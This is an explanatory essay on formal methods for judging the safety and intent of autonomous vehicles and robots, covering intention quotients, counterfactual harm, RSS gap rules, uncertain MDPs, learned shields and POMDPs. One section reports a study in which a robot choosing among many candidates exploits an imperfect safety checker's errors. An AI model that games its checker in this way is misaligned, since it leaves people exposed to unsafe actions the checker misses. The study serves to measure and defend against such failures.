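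(Both the paper and the thesis define a collision as a distance of at most 5 metres along the street *or* across it. Taken literally, that could include a pedestrian at the far end of the street, so "or" is presumably a misprint for "and".)

### Changing the circumstances

To get more evidence, the researchers examined how the same software would behave in slightly different circumstances. They describe three ways to generate these counterfactual scenarios. An expert can propose them, a program can vary chosen features of the scene, or a program can search for runs close to the recorded one by some measure of distance between states.

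The case study uses the second method. The program kept the recorded movements of the car and the pedestrian and varied five other features:

| Feature | Recorded value | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| Start of slippery stretch | 20 | 10 to 30 |
| End of slippery stretch | 45 | 35 to 55 |
| Slipperiness (1 is a normal road) | 2.5 | 1 to 4 |
| Pedestrian's readiness to step in front of the car | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
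| Truck blocking the view | Yes | Yes or no |

Each new run had to be possible in the model and end in a collision. But this car's software did not have to be able to produce it, because the method requires only that some action could lead from each state to the next.

The program added five scenarios at a time until it reached a verdict. These are the averages over five repetitions:

| Runs analysed | Intention quotient | Agency | Time |
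|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 s |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 s |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 s |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 s |

With 21 runs, both figures reached their thresholds, and the verdict was that there was evidence of intention. Cano Córdoba calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that everyone involved agree on them beforehand. The ranges need the same agreement, because agency is higher when the road is less slippery and the truck is gone. An investigator who wanted a verdict could get one sooner by choosing ranges that favour such scenes.

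The researchers then compared three driving programs on the same recorded run:

| Program | Runs analysed | Intention quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The three programs were almost impossible to tell apart on the recorded run alone, but a single scenario with high agency separated them clearly.

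However, the thesis explains that the researchers wrote both the recorded run and the first program by hand, and that they designed the program to hit the pedestrian whenever it could. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an answer the researchers already knew, but not how often it would be wrong about software trained in the usual way. Cano Córdoba suggests testing the verdicts against people's judgements of intention.

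Even the cautious program had an average avoidable risk of roughly 0.14 × 0.50 = 0.07. A safer option may have been available even when there is evidence that a car did not mean to hit someone.

### Intention, poor skill or a poor model?

A high intention quotient shows that the car acted much as it would have if its goal had been to crash. There can be other explanations, such as a different goal. The car that always rejoins traffic from the shoulder has a quotient of 1, even if its designers only wanted it to arrive on time, because the faster of its two options was also the more dangerous.

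Counterfactual scenarios help when the two goals require different actions. A driver who wants to hit a pedestrian waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable, while a reckless driver ignores the pedestrian. This is why the program that ignored the pedestrian scored in the middle of the scale.

Faulty perception can also produce evidence of intent. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that reads 30 km/h signs as 80 and therefore speeds only in slow zones. The method would find evidence of intentional speeding, although the car sped only because it misread the signs. Cano Córdoba argues that the verdict is still useful, because for other road users this systematic flaw is equivalent to intentional speeding. That is a good reason to make the manufacturer fix the car, but if investigators count systematic defects as intentional, they lose the distinction between intention and negligence that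 the method was supposed to provide.

Poor skill can also hide an intention. A car that is trying to cause a crash may act less dangerously than the most dangerous policy because its training ended too early, it has other goals, or its model of the road is inaccurate. This is why the threshold for intention is below 1.

The intention quotient therefore seems most useful for identifying software that deserves a closer look. Investigators can then examine what the system perceived and what its designers trained it to do. They also need the software in the form of a policy for the MDP, which takes extra work if the car uses a neural network.

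### Would the safer action have prevented this crash?

A safer action lowers the probability of a crash, but it might not have prevented the crash that happened. A Markov decision process usually isn't enough to determine whether it would have, because it gives the probability of a crash after each action separately and doesn't specify how often the same circumstances would lead to a crash after both.

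Suppose the car in the brake-or-swerve example brakes and crashes, when it could have swerved and stopped on the shoulder. The risk of a crash is 2% for braking and 0.5% for swerving. The car would crash whichever action it took in at most 0.5% of cases, so swerving would avoid at least 1.5 of the 2 percentage points of crashes that braking causes. The probability that swerving would have prevented this crash is therefore between 75% (1.5/2) and 100%.

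Now suppose the car swerves, stops on the shoulder and is hit there. Braking might have led to a crash in all such cases or in none of them, so the probability that it would have prevented the crash can be anything from 0% to 100%. We therefore can't use the model to rule out that braking, though more dangerous than swerving, would have turned out better.

Medicine has the same problem. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain that a randomised trial measures how many patients die with a treatment and how many die without it. Such a trial generally gives only bounds on how many die *because* of the treatment, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it.

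An exact answer requires a structural causal model, which calculates each outcome from the action and hidden factors, such as a patch of ice. To find out what another action would have led to, a program keeps the hidden factors consistent with what happened, changes the action and recalculates the outcome.

### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use such a model to define harm. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action:

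harm = Σ P(y* under the default, given what happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)).

Here y is the actual outcome, U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected, and the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default could have produced. The maximum makes cases where the default would have been worse count as zero rather than as negative harm.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a 20% death rate, so neither is safer if "safer" means a lower probability of death. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived untreated, while treatment 2 kills 20% of the half who would have lived, which is 10% of all patients. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

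The definition suits decisions that weigh harm against benefit relative to a fixed baseline. Richens and colleagues applied it to doses of the drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. Compared with the most effective dose, a somewhat lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90% and the treatment's benefit by only 2%.

Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its average utility minus the default's. If only crashes matter and the default is the safest permitted policy, the expected harm is therefore at least as large as the avoidable risk. Investigators can calculate this lower bound from an MDP, without a causal model.

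### Two defaults, opposite answers

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for that person than the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have led to something worse.

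In one example, a driverless car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. The car's standard procedure gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long. The car steers into a safety fence instead, and Bob is injured. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him more severely. Bob claims that he could have driven around the vehicle if the car had alerted him.

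Let the utility be 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 for the injury from the fence and 0 for the more severe injury. The formula of Richens and colleagues then gives these results:

| Default action | Bob's utility under the default | Harm from steering into the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | max(0, 0 − 0.5) = 0 |
| Alert Bob, if he is right about his driving | 1 | max(0, 1 − 0.5) = 0.5 |

The car did Bob no harm by the first default and considerable harm by the second.

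Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, whether Bob was harmed also depends on the default. He was not harmed if the default level is 0.5, but he was if it is 1. In the latter case, the harm was strict if alerting him was possible and would have worked, but not if the car's only alternative was to do nothing.

Beckers and colleagues regard the dependence on a default as a strength because it exposes what the two sides disagree about, and they don't try to resolve the dispute. Here the two sides disagree about whether Bob could have avoided the vehicle, a factual question that a good model of the car and the road could help to answer. They also disagree about what a passenger is entitled to expect, which is a question for law or public policy.

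Richens and colleagues suggest natural defaults, such as no treatment when judging a drug or standard practice when judging a doctor for negligence. In a follow-up, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues leave the question of what determines the default to further research.

### Objections to the definitions

Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, the default action can never cause harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a severe allergic reaction, the treatment clearly harmed the patient. But if following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that no treatment is the right default here. This resolves the example, but the answer then depends on someone picking a suitable default for each question.

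Richens and colleagues object in turn that the definition used by Beckers and colleagues classifies some harmless decisions as harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning and an officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But the definition relies on an account of causation that allows some facts to be held fixed while others change. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as harm.

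They also point out that the definition requires searching through possible actions and combinations of facts, which quickly becomes impractical. Beckers and colleagues expect the models in real disputes to be small. That seems reasonable for an inquiry into one crash with a few discrete options, where their definition is most useful. The definition would be a poor way to choose a dose or a steering angle from a continuous range.

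Sarvet and Stensrud question whether harm should depend on what would have happened to the same individual. They describe an alternative called interventionist harm, which occurs when someone chooses an action with a lower expected utility than another, given what they could know about the case. Trials can measure this, and it is closer to how medical ethics judges whether a doctor took due care. However, it can't distinguish the two treatments with the same death rate. It seems the better choice for judging driving software across many journeys, because the investigator needs only the probabilities that an MDP provides.

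A newer objection concerns choices between three or more actions. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an example with three ways to manage latent tuberculosis, a form of the infection that has not yet become active. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
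| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multi-drug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A hospital that switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so weak antibiotics fail the same test when compared with no treatment.

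Comparing expected utilities can't produce such a circle, because each treatment has a single number. If the ranks serve as utilities, all three treatments average 3.5. The harm formula of Richens and colleagues also avoids the circle if every action is compared with the same default, since each action then has a single expected harm. The circle arises when the default changes between comparisons, so investigators comparing three manoeuvres should use the same default for all of them.

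## Could a different model reverse the verdict?

A proof that one manoeuvre is safer than another holds for one model of the vehicle and the road. Another engineer could build an equally sensible model of the same situation and prove the opposite. The modelling choices most likely to reverse the result are the horizon, the merging of similar states, the assumed behaviour of other road users, and the transition probabilities.

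### The horizon

The earlier car with a failing sensor can pull over at a risk of 0.02 or drive on with a 1% chance of a crash every minute. Over two minutes, driving on has a risk of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, slightly less than pulling over. Over three minutes, its risk is 0.0297, so pulling over is safer.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that looking only a few steps ahead can hide a very large risk. In the crossroads task, software picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other brings a larger reward but can end in an unsafe state. In the gravity task, the software visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. A shield normally allows an action if its risk within a fixed number of steps, the lookahead, is at most 5%. Each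 table cell gives the software's reward after training, followed by the probability of an unsafe run.

| Lookahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 9.57, 40.1% | 24.61, 47.1% |
| 50 steps | 9.57, 40.1% | 19.36, 13.2% |
| 75 steps | 9.57, 40.1% | 13.55, 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.12, 0.0% | 8.27, 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12, 0.0% | 1.24, 1.5% |

In crossroads, the danger comes late, so a shield that looks 75 steps ahead still lets the software take the bad road. In gravity, the shield doesn't have to look a minimum distance ahead before it helps. The further it looks, the safer the software becomes and the less reward it earns.

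Over an unlimited horizon, every action can have the same risk, as is often the case in PAC-MAN, so the longest horizon isn't always the best one. Comparing the actions at many horizons is a precaution that takes little extra computation. Each round of value iteration adds one step to the horizon, so a program can record how two actions rank after each round and report where the ranking changes.

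### Merging states

Engineers often merge states that look alike to keep a model small. Suppose a car can swerve left or right. Swerving left puts it on a gravel verge with probability 0.1, where it crashes with probability 0.30. Swerving right puts it on a paved shoulder with probability 0.2, where it crashes with probability 0.05. Both swerves are otherwise safe, so the crash risk is 0.03 for swerving left and 0.01 for swerving right.

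Now the engineer merges the verge and the shoulder into one state, "off the road", with a single crash risk r. Left has a risk of 0.1r and right a risk of 0.2r. Left therefore looks safer whatever the value of r, so more data about r cannot correct the mistake.

A more careful engineer would give the merged state a range of 0.05 to 0.30. Left then has a risk between 0.005 and 0.03, and right has a risk between 0.01 and 0.06. These ranges overlap, so the smaller model can't be used to prove which action is safer, but it no longer gives the wrong answer.

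Merging states is harmless if they have the same probability of reaching a bad state. This is why the PAC-MAN safety model could leave out the dots. *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* (Engelen, Pérez and Rao, 2025) applies the idea to models with unknown probabilities and no choice of action. The paper's program merges states only if it can show they have equal probabilities of reaching the target for every value of the unknowns. It doesn't find all such states, but it runs very fast and shrinks some models considerably.

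### How hard will the car in front brake?

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a motorway with other cars on every side. No action by the car can guarantee that it won't be hit, and it could only avoid the situation by staying in the car park. So a useful proof has to assume that other drivers behave reasonably.

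Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical version of the duty of care in tort law. One of its rules is not to hit anyone from behind. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b_r or more. The front car brakes at no more than b_f. The first three terms are the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

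Suppose a car is following a slow lorry at a safe distance and could move into the next lane, where it would be 50 metres behind another car. Both cars would be travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car responds within 1 second, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 metres to stop. The minimum gap depends on how hard the front car might brake:

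| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Minimum gap | Is a 50-metre gap allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 41.5 m | Yes |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | No |
| No limit | 81.5 m | No |

If the model assumes the front car brakes at no more than 5 m/s², changing lanes and staying behind the lorry both avoid every collision in the model, so neither is safer in the strictest sense. Raising the limit to 8 m/s² makes staying safer, because changing lanes can then lead to a collision. If the engineer assumes 5 m/s² but the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car can hit it at 7.2 m/s (26 km/h).

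Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which responds properly whenever the gap becomes too small never hits the car in front, as long as the car in front behaves as assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a similar proof, checked by computer in KeYmaera X. In the basic single-lane version, a car can treat each neighbour separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration. These limits never conflict because none requires the car to speed up. If RSS also required a car to accelerate when someone approached from behind, it could require braking and acceleration at the same time.

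### Do the assumptions do most of the work?

A commenter on the essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* objects that RSS rules out accidents only in "an extremely simplified toy world". The commenter argues that the whole difficulty is extending the result to real roads.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives detailed reasons to worry that a different model could reverse the verdict. The front car may have better brakes or tyres than its manufacturer fitted. The rear car's brakes may be worn, wet or overheated. A downhill slope reduces braking, and so does a bend, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn. A car designed for the worst case of all of these would drive everywhere as if on an icy hill, and few people would want it.

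The formula for the minimum safe gap between two cars can also fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car starts braking at 4 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for 1 second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car stops in 45 metres and the front car in 50, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But two seconds after the front car starts braking, the rear car has travelled 36 metres and the front car only 32, so they would collide unless the initial gap was more than 4 metres. The original proof is valid because it assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's maximum, but using the formula without that assumption can give an unsafe answer.

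Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their parameters trade realism against usefulness, and want regulators to set them. The essay's author replies that RSS is meant to show that a car won't cause accidents, not that it will never be in one, and that ordinary engineering analysis can supply the failure rates of brakes and sensors. Tom Dietterich, another commenter, suggests the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposes measuring progress by how much researchers can reduce the assumptions.

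Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the driving conditions into many small domains, such as dry, flat roads, each with strict limits and its own proof. This lets a car keep a shorter gap on a dry road than on ice. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified its domain.

The critic seems right that the assumptions largely determine the verdict, but a proof still needs them, because no action on a busy road is safe against everything others could do. It would help if engineers also reported where the verdict changes. In the lane-change example, it changes at a braking rate of about 6.35 m/s². Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake above 1 g (9.8 m/s²). That limit leaves room for a car to brake much harder than 6.35 m/s², so permitting the lane change would mean betting that the driver ahead won't make a full emergency stop.

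### Intervals and parameters

An engineer who doesn't know the exact transition probabilities can use an interval MDP, which gives each one a lower and an upper bound and allows any probabilities within those bounds that add up to 1 for each action. The definition in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also requires every possible transition to have a lower bound above zero, so the uncertainty never changes which transitions are possible. The bounds for one state and action don't depend on the probabilities chosen for any other.

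A parametric MDP instead uses formulas with unknown quantities, called parameters. The same parameter can appear in many transitions, and fixing its value everywhere gives an ordinary MDP.

The difference matters a great deal when comparing actions. Suppose a car can take route A or route B on a night when the roads may be icy. The probability of ice, p, is the same for both and lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. The risks are

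A: 0.01 + 0.20p and B: 0.005 + 0.15p.

| p | Risk of A | Risk of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Route B is safer than route A for every value of p, because the risk of A exceeds the risk of B by 0.005 + 0.05p, which is always positive. The ranges of the two risks overlap when calculated separately (0.03 to 0.11 for A and 0.02 to 0.08 for B), but A would have the lower risk only if we combined a low p for A with a high p for B. We can't do that, because both routes have the same weather and therefore the same p.

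A comparison should therefore give an uncertain parameter the same value for both actions when they share it. Treating the parameter as separate for each action doesn't produce a false proof, because it only adds combinations that can't occur, but it can make a true claim impossible to prove. Treating separate parameters as shared is more dangerous, because it can prove a false claim. If A crosses a mountain and B follows the coast, each needs its own p, because B could be riskier on a night when only the coast freezes. A proof that relies on a shared parameter needs evidence that the two actions share it.

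Shared parameters also help engineers learn more from the same data. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) give the example of a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability that communication succeeds is a known weighted sum of the two unknown reliabilities. Suppose measurements put one reliability between 0.8 and 0.9 and the other between 0.6 and 0.7. At a position that weights them equally, the probability must lie between 0.7 and 0.8, even if the rover has never been there. An interval MDP that learned each transition's interval separately would allow anything from 0 to 1 at that position.

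Schnitzer and colleagues found that this approach gives much tighter estimates than separate intervals. But finding the best policy for a model with shared parameters is NP-hard in general, so they replace the exact set of possible values with larger sets that are easier to handle. The guarantees still hold, but they are weaker.

### Proving the order for every parameter value

The most direct method is to write each risk as a formula and subtract one from the other, as with the two routes. A tool can do this for larger models once the policy is fixed. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) reports a circuit model with about 300,000 states whose formula had 4,640 terms and took about 90 seconds to compute. But such formulas can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

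Parameter lifting avoids the formula. It gives every state its own copy of each parameter and lets each copy take its lowest or highest value, which turns the problem into ordinary model checking. This drops the requirement that all copies of a parameter have the same value, but splitting the parameter's range into smaller pieces compensates for this. With p between 0.1 and 0.2, route A has a risk of at least 0.03 and route B at most 0.035, so these bounds don't show which is safer. With p between 0.1 and 0.15, the bound for B falls to 0.0275, which proves that B is safer. Eight pieces of this width cover the whole range, and the same test succeeds in each.

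Neural network verifiers split their input regions for a similar reason. A weakness of both methods is that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Jansen, Junges and Katoen recommend parameter lifting when the sharing has little effect or there are at most about 15 parameters.

Monotonicity can reduce the work further. The difference between routes A and B rises with p, so checking that it is positive at p = 0.1 is enough. Engelen, Pérez and Rao describe a way to turn the comparison itself into a question about monotonicity. Add a new starting state that leads to route A with probability q and to route B otherwise. Its risk is

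q × A + (1 − q) × B = B + q × (A − B).

If this risk never falls as q rises, whatever the value of p, then A is never safer than B. A program that checks monotonicity can therefore also compare actions.

The general problem is about as hard as checking whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real values of its variables, so practical programs use shortcuts. *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (Spel, Junges and Katoen, 2019) describes a program that works backwards from the target and orders states by their probability of reaching it, using the fact that each state's probability lies between those of its worst and best successors. From this order, the program tries to establish whether the overall probability rises or falls with each parameter, and it returns "unknown" if it can't. In one of the paper's examples, two states have probabilities p and 1 − p. Their order reverses at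 p = 1/2, so no single order is correct for the whole range.

It's tempting to check only the lowest and highest values of a parameter. That works for the two routes because the difference between their risks is a straight line, but it can fail when a model contains loops. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare two policies whose values differ by

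x(1 − x) / (4 − x),

where x is an unknown probability between 0 and 1. The difference is zero at both ends, so a check of the ends would find a tie. In between, the first policy is always better, by up to 0.072 when x is about 0.54. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* gives a similar example for an interval MDP, in which a policy's largest loss occurs inside the range.

Engelen, Junges and colleagues also show that a program can compare two policies in polynomial time if they have no uncertain transitions in common, because it can evaluate each one separately. If the policies share uncertain transitions, the problem is coNP-hard, which means that researchers don't expect a polynomial-time algorithm. The shared transitions that made it possible to prove route B safer therefore also make large comparisons difficult.

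### Learning the probabilities

Engineers usually estimate these ranges from data, and it takes a lot of data to tell two small risks apart. The risks in the original brake-or-swerve example were 0.02 and 0.005, so the intervals separate only if each extends less than 0.0075 from its estimate. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, this takes about 39,000 trials of each action for 95% confidence in both intervals together. Around 780 of the braking trials would end in a crash. Clopper–Pearson intervals, which Schnitzer and colleagues suggest, are tighter for rare events. They would need roughly 1,200 trials of each action if the observed crash rates matched the true ones, and even that many is practical only in simulation.

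Brorholt and colleagues studied software that collects this data while it is learning a task. They assume the designers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The software starts with almost no information and a very cautious shield. It counts the transitions that occur, and after every 1,000 runs a program turns the counts into an interval MDP and computes a new shield. If no action meets the 5% limit, the shield allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

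A robust shield judges an action by the highest risk in its interval, while an optimistic shield uses the lowest. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic shield allows it. But a robust shield can keep blocking an action that is actually safer. For example, the software may have used one route often enough to narrow its estimated risk to between 7% and 9%, but hardly tried another, whose true risk is 4% but whose interval runs from 1% to 30%. A robust shield ranks the familiar route as safer and then blocks the attempts that would correct the ranking. To reduce this problem, the researchers made the software ignore the shield and choose a random action in 5% of steps.

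The experiments covered five simulated tasks, and each experiment was repeated 100 times. In the crossroads task, the final policy was never unsafe with the learned shield, but it was unsafe in 40.1% of runs without a shield. In the gravity task, the learned shield reduced unsafe runs from 99.2% to about 4%. A shield computed from the true probabilities was about as safe there, with 4.5% of runs unsafe, but the software earned more than twice the reward with it (19.86 against 8.27).

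The results were worse in a task where an aircraft has to avoid another that changes height at random. About 8% of runs were unsafe, more than the 5% limit. Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to the kind of trap described above, where the software settles on an imperfect route because it has too little data about the alternatives. Updating the shield more often increased the share of unsafe runs, from 7.0% with an update every 2,000 runs to 12.9% with an update every 250.

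These are experimental results, not guarantees. Only one of the three estimation methods tested produces intervals that contain the true probabilities with a stated confidence, and it sometimes needed more data than the software collected. The main experiments used a different method that learns faster but has no such guarantee. The shield also doesn't account for risks the software has already taken, so the 5% limit doesn't apply to a whole run.

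### Choosing among many candidates

A slightly inaccurate model can still rank two actions correctly if their risks are far enough apart. Errors are more likely to matter when a robot picks the best of dozens of actions, since the model may rank an action first only because it underestimates that action's risk.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested this with a simulated robot arm. A neural network turns camera images and a written instruction into up to 75 candidate movements. A checker then predicts the next five control steps for each candidate and scores it, giving equal weight to safety and progress. The robot carries out the highest-scoring candidate, and the process repeats.

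The researchers left the robot and its surroundings unchanged and put errors only into the checker. One version added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the predicted arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table shows how the outcomes changed as the number of candidates rose. The first two rows cover all 60 test cases, and the researchers picked the other rows because they showed strong effects.

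| Tasks and checker | Candidates | Task completed safely | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, perfect checker | 1 to 75 | 43.8% to 49.8% | 10.3% to 4.5% |
| All cases, imperfect checkers | 1 to 75 | 43.8% to 47.0% | 10.3% to 9.1% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too strong | 30 to 75 | 82% to 70% | 10% to 18% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 to 50 | 60% to 20% | 40% to 80% |
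| Handing over a drink, position errors | 5 to 75 | 50% to 10% | 0% to 0% |

On average, even an imperfect checker helped a little, but it lost most of the safety improvement that a perfect one provided. The banana and drink results come from only ten runs for each number of candidates, so the exact percentages mean little. The result for the human-safety tasks is stronger because it comes from 18 runs per task, and safe completion still fell from 77% to 64%.

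To find the cause, Khattar and colleagues counted missed unsafe choices, where the robot selects an action that the checker wrongly predicts to be safe. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the count went from 17 to 50 when the predicted arm was too weak, and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. We should expect this increase. If one candidate in a hundred is an unsafe action that looks safe, a set of five has a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 75 has a 53% chance. The robot won't always pick the unsafe action, but it has many more opportunities to.

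For position errors, the researchers applied a stricter rule to a fixed set of recorded decisions. The rule discards every candidate with a predicted violation and picks the remaining one that makes the most progress. Missed unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this increase may have occurred because the researchers excluded decisions where no candidate looked safe, and there were 268 of these with five candidates but none with 75. The rule can't eliminate missed unsafe choices in any case, because it relies on the same faulty predictions.

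A guaranteed limit on the checker's error would help, as it does for neural networks that score actions, because the limit holds no matter how many candidates there are. A low average error isn't enough, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one with an unusually large error.

Khattar and colleagues tried two simpler remedies. One picks at random among the candidates, strongly favouring those with high scores. When the model underestimated the arm's strength, the best setting of this method raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The method helped less with position errors, and no single setting was best for every kind of error.

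The other remedy adjusts the weights of safety and progress to suit each kind of error. It raised safe completion with 75 candidates to 86% on the human-safety tasks in the table, but over a wider set of tasks it made the results worse when the predicted arm was too weak. For position errors, the fitting procedure gave the safety score a weight of zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

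## How large a real system can be checked, and does the proof hold there?

The brake-or-swerve model has only a few states. At a real junction, several road users move at once, and a complete model needs a separate state for every combination of what they could be doing.

### Counting the states

Suppose a car meets four other road users, and the model allows 100 positions for each of the five, which makes 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ joint states. If each can also have one of ten speeds, there are 10¹⁵. If each also has one of three intentions (turning, going straight on or giving way), there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁷, and each additional road user multiplies the total by 3,000.

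Memory is often the first limit. Probabilistic model checkers now very often list every state and transition in memory, as Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues explain in *UMB* (2026), a paper on a shared file format for these tools. Suppose the states are only the 10¹⁰ combinations of positions. If the car has three actions and each of the four others can stay or move, every state has 3 × 2⁴ = 48 transitions. Storing an 8-byte probability and an 8-byte address for each transition takes 768 bytes per state, or nearly 8 terabytes in all.

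Models with a few million states can be checked, and the relational model checker of Gerlach and colleagues took 48 seconds on one with nearly 8 million. Much larger models can be checked if their structure is repetitive. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had more than 10¹⁰ states. Decision diagrams suit such models because they store a repeated pattern once instead of listing every state. But the Bluetooth models contained no choice of action, and traffic probably has much less repetition than a communication protocol, so a junction model with that many states is unlikely to be checkable.

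The choice of algorithm matters too. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a model of an attack on Bitcoin with 11,475 states, which Storm reduced to 7,551 by merging equivalent ones. One algorithm then checked a time-limited property in 13 seconds. The researchers stopped another after two minutes without a result.

### What the car can't see

In an MDP, the policy always receives the current state, but a real car's sensors may not be able to detect whether a pedestrian is behind a parked van. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by giving the policy only observations, such as sensor readings, from which it has to infer the state.

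Suppose a pedestrian is behind the van with probability 0.1. Driving past at full speed has a crash risk of 0.06 if the pedestrian is there and zero otherwise. Slowing down has a risk of 0.004 either way, because another car may hit this one from behind. An MDP lets the policy slow down only when the pedestrian is there, for a risk of 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.0004. The real car has to make the same choice in both cases. Its risk is 0.006 if it drives on and 0.004 if it slows down.

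This can reverse a comparison. If the car could take another street with a risk of 0.002, the MDP would rate the street with the van as five times safer, when it is really twice as dangerous.

Sensor readings complicate matters further. Suppose a sensor detects a hidden pedestrian 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If it detects nothing, the probability that someone is there falls to

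0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.023.

The risk of driving on is now 0.06 × 0.023 = 0.0014, so driving on has become safer than slowing down. The right choice depends on the car's belief, which is the probability it assigns to each possible state. Here the belief is a single number, but a model with a million states needs a million probabilities, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Even a sensor with two readings can produce about 10¹⁵ different histories in 50 steps.

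In 1999, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a goal with a probability above a given limit over an unlimited horizon. It is also undecidable whether some policy keeps the risk of a crash below a given limit. Comparing two actions is no easier, because if one has a known risk equal to that limit, the comparison answers the same question.

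With a fixed horizon, the number of histories is finite, so an algorithm can always find the answer, though it may take far too long. An algorithm can also decide whether some policy is certain to avoid every bad state, because that depends only on which states are possible and not on how likely they are.

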